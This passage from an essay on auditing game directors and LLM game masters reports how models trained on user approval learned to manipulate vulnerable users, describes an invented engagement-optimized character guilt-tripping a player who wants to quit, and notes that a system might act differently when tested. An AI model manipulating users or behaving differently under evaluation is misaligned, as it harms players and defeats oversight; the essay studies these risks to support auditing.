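In the trial, Fang and colleagues randomized the kind of chatbot and conversation but not the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have talked to the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. It therefore doesn't show that chatbots make people lonely, although it is often cited as proof that they do. It does give a studio reason to check on its heaviest users and to doubt that a warmer voice will solve the problem.

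### Training on approval

A studio could go further than testing prompts and train its game master on players' reactions. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this on small models by rewarding them when simulated users approved of their replies. The models learned to manipulate users, and in one setting a model told a recovering addict to take a small dose of methamphetamine to get through the week because that user would reward the advice.

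Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable in this way, the models could learn to identify them and behave normally with everyone else. A studio that tested such a game master on a few dozen typical players would probably miss the problem. With 50 testers, the chance that none belongs to a 2% group is 0.98^50, or about 36%, and even a vulnerable tester might never have the conversation that triggers the behavior. Safety training and filtering out bad examples sometimes helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

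Those experiments used simulated users and older models, but a milder version of the problem soon reached real users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and most users in a small trial had liked it, although some expert testers thought it felt slightly off.

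A thumbs-up button in a game would create a similar risk. Players would probably approve of a game master that let every clever plan succeed, at least for the first few evenings. A good human game master sometimes lets a plan fail because failure improves the story, or because the players will enjoy escaping the consequences more than success.

### When the player says it's time to stop

Suppose a player is exploring an abandoned lighthouse with Tomas, a fisherman the game master has played for three weeks. At 10:50 p.m. they find a locked door, and the player types that she has to go to bed.

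A director optimizing for engagement has Tomas grab her sleeve. He heard someone breathing behind the door, and he can't face it alone. If she says again that she's leaving, he reminds her that she promised not to abandon him as his brother did. The director has him mention his brother because she stayed an extra half hour the last time the brother came up.

A director optimizing for wellbeing has the character Tomas push a barrel against the door and say that it will hold until tomorrow. The game saves, and no character asks the player when she'll be back.

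The author's director is harder to predict. If the author wanted the door to be a cliffhanger, Tomas may also hear breathing, and the chapter ends there. If the scene works only when the player sees the room before she has time to think, the director might tell her the chapter has five minutes left and let her decide. It has no reason to mention the brother unless he belongs in the scene.

A director with either objective could use the breathing behind the door, since serial writers have used cliffhangers for centuries and many readers love them. The director's objective shows more in how it responds when the player repeats that she's leaving, and in what it does at the end of the mystery. The author's director closes the story when the keeper's secret comes out, while a director rewarded for sessions has a reason to prolong it by adding a second lighthouse.

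Whom Tomas is talking to also matters. In a tragedy, a character may well beg another not to go, and a rule against all such pleading would ruin good scenes. Pleading becomes a problem when Tomas uses it to discourage the player from closing the game. A studio can handle quitting outside the fiction, with a command that always saves and exits before any character speaks.

### What a game master can do better than fixed code

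These risks could lead a studio to avoid LLM game masters entirely, but players would then lose a game that can adapt to the time they have. A fixed game's save points and chapter endings won't suit everyone's schedule. Suppose a player has 20 minutes and there are three eight-minute scenes left. In a fixed game, she will run out of time during the third. A game master can combine two of the scenes, or end the second on a quiet moment and leave the third for another day.

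A story director can also rescue a story that the player has accidentally broken. In simulation, the repair manager did this for the hunter who killed the wolf too soon. The author's structure need not limit the player's freedom. A skilled game master can make the planned ending feel like the player's own doing, and Clerc, Sallak and colleagues cite earlier work in which players in human-led sessions tended to feel freer when the story was better structured.

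Tahmasbi, Esrafilian and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Master LLMs for Task-Based Role-Play*, show that a game run by a language model can have a fixed length and a purpose besides engagement. Their game master teaches English slang through a spoken adventure of 12 turns in three phases. Players' decisions create different paths within a phase, but the paths meet before the next phase begins. The game master works five chosen phrases into the dialogue, and the screen shows how often the player has used each one.

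Fourteen international students, seven in each group, either played the game or took a lesson of the same number of turns from an AI teacher. The players learned more, and after a week they still showed an improvement of 21% to 27%. With such small groups, this is only weak evidence that the story teaches better than the lesson. The game master has freedom over the dialogue, but the code ends the game after twelve turns, even if the student is enjoying it.

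## How to audit a game director

Anyone can play the slang game and confirm that it ends after twelve turns. It's harder to confirm what a director rewards, because even an honest studio can describe its director incorrectly. Suppose a design document lists enjoyment as the objective, but the engineers had no measure of enjoyment, so they trained the director to increase the number of players who came back the next day. The studio then compared four trained versions and released the one that earned the most in its first week. An auditor who read only the document wouldn't learn that the director was trained for return visits and selected for revenue.

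Researchers already audit the software behind social media feeds. They give a system many inputs and use the outputs to infer its hidden workings, according to a definition quoted in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025). That study recorded Reddit's r/popular feed for 11 months, and because the feed is available to everyone, the researchers didn't have to pose as different users. A game with fixed difficulty is also easy to check, but a director treats each player differently, so an auditor has to get inside access from the company or pose as many different players.

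### What the company's records can show

The quickest way to audit a game director is to read the formula that scores outcomes, the definitions of the labels in the training data, and the criteria for releasing a new version. An auditor could tell from the formula in EA's match-three system, without watching anybody play, that a failed attempt counts as much as a successful one. The label definitions matter because "churn" can mean 30 minutes without a match or seven days without one. For an LLM game master, the auditor would need the prompts, any player ratings used in training, and the results that led the studio to prefer one prompt over another.

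Reading the objective doesn't show what the director does to players. A director rewarded for rounds might spend nearly all its time helping people who are stuck, or it might arrange narrow losses. Past A/B tests, in which a studio gives a change to a random group and compares it with everyone else, are more informative about effects. They also show what the studio itself values. Here are four invented tests:

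| Change tested | Next-day returns | Players glad they played | Released? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Easier boards after five failures | +0.8 points | +1.5 points | Yes |
| Streak that expires at midnight | +1.2 points | −0.9 points | Yes |
| Clearer stopping points | −0.4 points | +2.0 points | No |
| New order of levels | −0.1 points | −0.2 points | No |

The studio released both changes that raised returns and neither of the others, regardless of how players felt. An auditor can infer a studio's preferences from its choices, just as they can infer players' preferences from theirs. Four decisions could fit this pattern by coincidence, but a large studio may have hundreds to examine.

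The main weakness is that the studio chose what to measure. It may never have asked whether players were glad, and a two-week test can't detect a habit that takes a year to form. The auditor should also get the full list of tests from the testing software, because a studio that picks its own examples will probably leave out the embarrassing ones.

### Holdouts and the number of players they need

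A long-running holdout can measure effects that short tests can miss. The studio randomly chooses some players to play without the director for a year and keeps them in that group through every update. An independent team surveys both groups, including people who have quit. The difference between the groups' results is the combined effect of everything the director has learned to do.

A holdout can't show which of the director's behaviors caused a difference between the groups. In competitive games, the groups also affect each other's matches. Some players in the holdout will miss help they needed, so a studio might compare the director with a simple rule that helps anyone who fails ten times, rather than with no help at all.

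The harms an auditor cares about may be rare, which makes them hard to detect. Suppose 2.0% of players in the holdout exceed their own time limit, and the auditor wants to know whether the director raises this to 2.5%. The sample-size formula from the proposed six-month experiment works here too, again with an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level. The difference δ is 0.005 and the variance σ² is about 0.022, so each group needs

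n = 15.7 × 0.022 / 0.005² ≈ 13,800

players, or about 27,600 in total. Half a percentage point may sound too small to bother with, but in a game with a million players it means 5,000 more people exceeding their limits.

Smaller studies will usually miss it:

| Players per group | Expected to exceed their limit | Chance of detecting the rise |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 10 vs. 12 or 13 | 8% |
| 2,000 | 40 vs. 50 | 19% |
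| 5,000 | 100 vs. 125 | 39% |
| 13,800 | 276 vs. 345 | 80% |

A small study that finds no difference doesn't rule out harm. If 2.0% of players in each group of 500 exceeded their limits, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 1.7 percentage points, so the director could have nearly doubled that rate.

The required sample size is the main reason to want access to company data. In the seven-game study by Vuorre and colleagues, at most 3% of invited players responded, even though the publishers supplied the logs. At that rate, an outside team would have to invite 920,000 people to get 27,600 participants. If players set their limits inside the game, the company already has everyone's limits and hours.

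Testing subgroups takes even more data. If a tenth of players are under 18, each group needs about 138,000 players to include 13,800 minors. An auditor who tests 20 subgroups at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm even if the director harms nobody. It therefore makes sense to name the important subgroups in advance and repeat any test that gives a surprising result.

A small outside panel is still useful for checking that the company's data are genuine. Suppose 500 players give the auditor their own play records, and the auditor compares these with the company's logs. If the company had altered 1% of its records at random, the chance of finding at least one altered record would be 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. The check works only if the company doesn't know who the 500 players are.

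### Checking published odds

The best precedents for outside audits of games come from Leon Xiao, a researcher at City University of Hong Kong who checks whether games follow loot box rules. In Britain, Xiao's team examined the 100 most popular iPhone games before and after the industry's own rules took effect in July 2024. The study, published by the Royal Society (2025), found that only 8.6% of the games consistently disclosed the odds and 23.5% mentioned loot boxes in their marketing. None sought explicit parental consent before letting under-18s buy loot boxes.

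Disclosure was much more common in South Korea, where the law requires it and regulators check. *Better than Industry Self-Regulation* (Xiao and Park, 2025) found paid loot boxes in 90 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games there, and 84.4% of those 90 disclosed odds. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since a game can disclose some odds without doing so consistently.

Taiwanese law requires games to disclose the percentage chance of getting each item in a loot box. Huang, Xiao and Xiong (2026), in *Warning! Poor Compliance with Loot Box Probability Disclosure and Warning Regulations*, recorded an hour of play in each of 100 games, 93 of which had loot boxes. About 74% of those 93 games complied for at least one box, but only 25% complied for every box the researchers found. An auditor who had checked only the most prominent box would have reported three times the compliance. An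 hour of play from a new account will also miss boxes that appear later in the game.

These audits check whether a game publishes odds, but not whether those odds are accurate. South Korea's Fair Trade Commission fined Nexon in January 2024, mainly over "Cubes," paid items in *MapleStory* that randomly change a character's equipment. KED Global reports that all possible results were equally likely when Nexon introduced Cubes in May 2010, but that the company changed the odds that September without telling players. From August 2011 to March 2021, some of the most popular results never appeared, though KED Global notes that Nexon issued a notice in August 2011 saying nothing had changed. The Asia Business Daily's *Nexon Fined 11.6 Billion KRW for 'Item Probability Manipulation' Files Cancellation Lawsuit* reports that the company sued to cancel the fine.

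An outsider could test published odds by buying boxes. If a game lists a 1% chance of a sword, 300 boxes without one would be suspicious, since at that rate it happens only about 5% of the time. At $2 a box, the test costs $600. But if the true chance is 0.8%, the auditor needs about 18,000 boxes, which cost $36,000, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. And if the odds depend on the player, the auditor can't simply add together results from different accounts. An auditor with access to the game's settings could look up the odds, then use a sample of real openings to check that the game uses them.

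### Test players who differ in one trait

To find out whether a director treats big spenders or distressed players differently, an auditor can create accounts that behave identically except for that trait. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, did this on the social network X after the 2024 US election. They ran 1,120 accounts, each controlled by an AI model with one of 14 personas. The 80 accounts for each persona followed the same instructions, but some had a different age, gender or location from the baseline. For two values of a trait, s₁ and s₀, the effect is

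Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

where Y is whatever the auditor measures, such as the share of toxic posts, E is its average, and π is the fixed way the account behaves. Comparing real users can't isolate this effect, because people of different ages also behave differently.

Morosini and colleagues found that changing a trait mostly had no significant effect when averaged over all personas. But for individual personas, they found about twice as many significant effects as chance would produce, in different directions. A game director might similarly show more offers to distressed beginners and fewer to distressed experts, and auditors who reported only the average would find no effect.

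An auditor could have the same AI player use two accounts, one of them credited with $500 of past purchases. If that account got harder boards than the other just before an offer of extra moves, the director would be responding to spending, directly or through something related to it. This test is easiest with the studio's help, since an outsider would have to spend $500 on each account with that purchase history.

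The AI player also needs to make the kinds of mistakes people make, or the director may respond to it differently than it would to a human. In multiplayer games, a thousand test accounts would spoil real people's matches. The accounts on X never posted anything of their own, which limited their effect on other users, but an opponent in a shooter directly affects everyone else in the match. The studio could run these tests on a private server.

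Findings from test accounts can also go out of date. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier audits of TikTok's recommendations, one of them more than three years old. That study had found that following a creator affected recommendations most, but Mosnar and colleagues found that watching videos had the strongest effect. The choice of metric could also completely change the findings. They ran pairs of identical accounts to measure how much recommendations differ by chance, and any audit of a game director should do the same.

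Mosnar and colleagues then used European data protection law to request the records TikTok held on the researchers' test accounts. The records suggested that in some tests the recommender may have ignored the accounts' likes and follows, so part of the apparent change may have come from the test setup.

### Records donated by players

Real players can give auditors records of years of ordinary play, which test accounts lack. They can request their data from a company and pass it on, or share recordings of their conversations with a game master. People who volunteer may differ from other players, and they choose what to share. The records also don't show what would have happened to each player under another director.

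Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, tried to infer what chatbots seem to reward from about 47,000 turns of conversation. They sorted users' messages into five types, such as distress or asking for help, and the chatbots' replies into seven, such as advice, follow-up questions and pushback. They then used inverse reinforcement learning, which finds the reward that best explains a system's observed choices. In the data that followed 110 people for four weeks, GPT-4.1 gradually asked distressed users fewer questions, a change that a test with a single conversation couldn't have detected.

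Chu and colleagues say the method can't recover the objective a company used in training. A game director that saves the game as soon as the player says goodnight might have been rewarded for wellbeing, or for retention over a year, since players dislike being pestered. Both objectives explain the behavior equally well, at least until the mystery ends and the director has to decide whether to extend the story.

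The study also had practical limits that a game audit would share. The researchers kept only 145 of 553 donated transcripts after removing short ones and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity. Most of what a game would produce is role-play. The AI model that labeled the replies missed about two-thirds of those in which a chatbot set a boundary, pushed back or referred someone to other help.

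### Testing what a game master says

An auditor can test an LLM game master by holding thousands of conversations with it. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to elicit manipulative behavior, producing 9,240 replies. On average, 48% of the replies contained the behavior that the prompt was meant to elicit. The rate for "user retention" was 77%, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. These models are now old, and because the prompts were adversarial, the results don't measure how often the models manipulated ordinary users.

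*DarkBench* would also be a poor test of a game. Its "user retention" category covers attempts to foster friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is, and another category covers replies that suggest the chatbot is a person. Tomas the fisherman would fail both by being a convincing character. Kran and colleagues took one reply per prompt and couldn't test the private instructions that companies give their chatbots, which in a game would contain the game's whole story.

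De Freitas and colleagues, who showed that manipulative replies to goodbyes can keep people talking, also tested finished companion apps. They had an AI model pose as a user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Two people coded the final replies and judged 59% of PolyBuzz's manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's, 13.5% of Chai's and none of Flourish's.

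Even the result for Flourish leaves some doubt, because an app that manipulates 1.5% of users who say goodbye still has a 5% chance of showing no manipulative replies in 200 such conversations. Only 12% of real conversations from Flourish and 23% from an older chatbot contained a goodbye, so an auditor must also test what happens when a player goes quiet or closes the game.

Longer tests can detect behavior that builds up over a conversation. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier benchmark that tested for 14 humanlike behaviors in five-turn conversations. For nine of the behaviors, at least half the instances first appeared after the opening turn. In the *CoMPASS* tests, an AI model played four invented users, including a 58-year-old widower. The users grew more attached to a chatbot over up to 12 turns, while in control conversations the same users showed no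 attachment. Across 800 conversations with eight models, six models encouraged the attachment significantly more when users pressed them in every way the researchers tested.

That result came from one AI judge. Singh and colleagues had a second AI judge score the same conversations, and the two reached opposite conclusions in 10 of 24 planned comparisons. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 across all the conversations, mostly because they agreed about which models were worse. Within a single model, the average correlation was only 0.47. A studio comparing two versions of its own game master would be relying on this weaker agreement, so it should also have people read a random sample of the conversations.

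An audit could test how a game responds when the player wants to stop, hesitates over a purchase, or mentions being lonely. Each situation needs a control. For example, the auditor could compare a player who says she is going to bed, but leaves her character in the lighthouse, with a player who only sends her character to bed. The auditor should fail the game if one of its characters pleads with the first player to stay, or if the game doesn't save until she has replied to the plea.

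### A minimum audit record

A studio should keep a short record for each director and update it with every major change. This one is for an invented match-three game:

| Entry | Example | How an auditor can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Expected rounds over 30 days; the studio releases a version only if next-day returns don't fall | Read the scoring code, training labels and past release decisions |
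| Inputs | Level, number of attempts, results of the last 50 rounds | Compare the list with the data the software loads |
| Forbidden inputs | Purchases, estimated mood, private messages | Change each one in test accounts and compare the boards |
| Subgroup results | Share exceeding their own limit, for minors, past spenders and the heaviest players | Recalculate from the holdout |
| Stopping rules | No encouragement to continue after the player's limit; switch the director off if overruns rise 0.5 points above the holdout | Search the logs for breaches |
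| Who can order a change | A named manager outside the revenue team | Ask for a case in which the manager did so |

The list of forbidden inputs needs a live test because a director can often infer a forbidden input from the data it still receives. A player with an expensive costume has probably spent money, so removing the purchase history while leaving the costume in the data achieves little.

The last entry is easy to neglect. If only the head of revenue can switch the director off, the studio may take months to act on a finding that the director harms heavy players. The studio should also set its stopping threshold before seeing any results, or it will be tempted to decide that 0.5 points was too strict.

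### Obstacles

Companies treat these systems as trade secrets, partly for good reason, since publishing a matchmaking formula would help cheaters. An auditor can read the code under a confidentiality agreement and publish the objective and the results without the exact settings. To protect privacy, a studio can let the auditor run analyses on the studio's servers and take away only group totals. The auditor then depends on the studio for the raw data, so it is more important to compare that data with players' own copies.

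Constant updates are harder to deal with. Mosnar and colleagues needed about nine person-months to repeat the TikTok audits, but a studio might retrain its director every night. The studio could save a dated copy of each version, run the same automatic tests on each one, and do a full review only when the objective, the inputs or the director's permitted actions change.

A director may also behave differently when someone tests it. This can be deliberate, as with Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognized emissions tests and cut pollution only then. It can also be accidental, if the director has little data on a new account or the game's anti-bot software treats test players as suspicious. Singh and colleagues saw no sign in the replies that the chatbots suspected a test, but a model might detect one without mentioning it. The best check is to compare tests with a random sample of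 real sessions. If Tomas never pleads with 500 test players but pleads with 4% of real ones, the auditor should trust the real sessions.

Auditors paid by the studio have a reason to be lenient, because they want to be hired again. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for yearly independent audits. The Act bans fees that depend on the result and limits how long a platform can keep the same auditor, but platforms still choose their auditors. A regulator could instead assign auditors and charge the industry for them.

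An independent audit isn't enough if nobody acts on its findings. Xiao's team reported the British games that broke the rules to the government and to the trade body Ukie, which had promised severe fines and removal from app stores. More than six months later, neither had taken enforcement action, according to the Royal Society. Both had also refused the team's invitation to say in advance how they would interpret the results.

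### What the law lets outsiders obtain

Regulators can already obtain a lot of information when they suspect a company of breaking the law. The EU's rules on cooperation between consumer authorities let them demand documents and data, inspect premises and make test purchases under a false identity. The Commission proposed a replacement for these rules alongside the Digital Fairness Act, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes. In the United States, the FTC can compel a company under investigation to hand over documents. But an authority usually needs a reason to investigate, and players can't easily supply one if they don't know the director exists.

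Researchers can get much less. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to internal data to study risks to society, but only from very large online platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Sas and colleagues point out that this leaves out games, and suggest requiring companies to report on the algorithms they use to increase engagement.

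Such reports might not reveal much. Albert and colleagues write that in three rounds of risk assessments under the Digital Services Act, platforms largely avoided addressing the risks of designing for engagement. The researchers propose shifting the burden of proof to companies, which would have to explain a suspicious pattern and disclose the relevant evidence. For a game director, the pattern might be a run of hard boards before every offer.

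European players can request their own data under the General Data Protection Regulation. The company's reply should include their play history and probably any churn score it has assigned them, but it won't include the director's objective or other players' results. Researchers who rely on these requests have to recruit players one at a time.

South Korea comes closest to requiring companies to disclose how an adaptive system works. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, if a loot box's odds change, the company must publish the starting odds, the conditions that change them and how the change works. The authorities fined one developer for selling a box for about five years without disclosing that players had to use it a certain number of times before they could win a particular item. The developer said it was an honest mistake, but the law doesn't require intent. Xiao and Park want the law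 to require companies to give researchers data as well.

The Korean rules cover paid random items, so they don't apply to a director that adjusts opponents or difficulty. But they show that a government can require a studio to publish what triggers a hidden change. A studio that can list the conditions that improve a player's odds of getting an item could also list the conditions that make the game easier.
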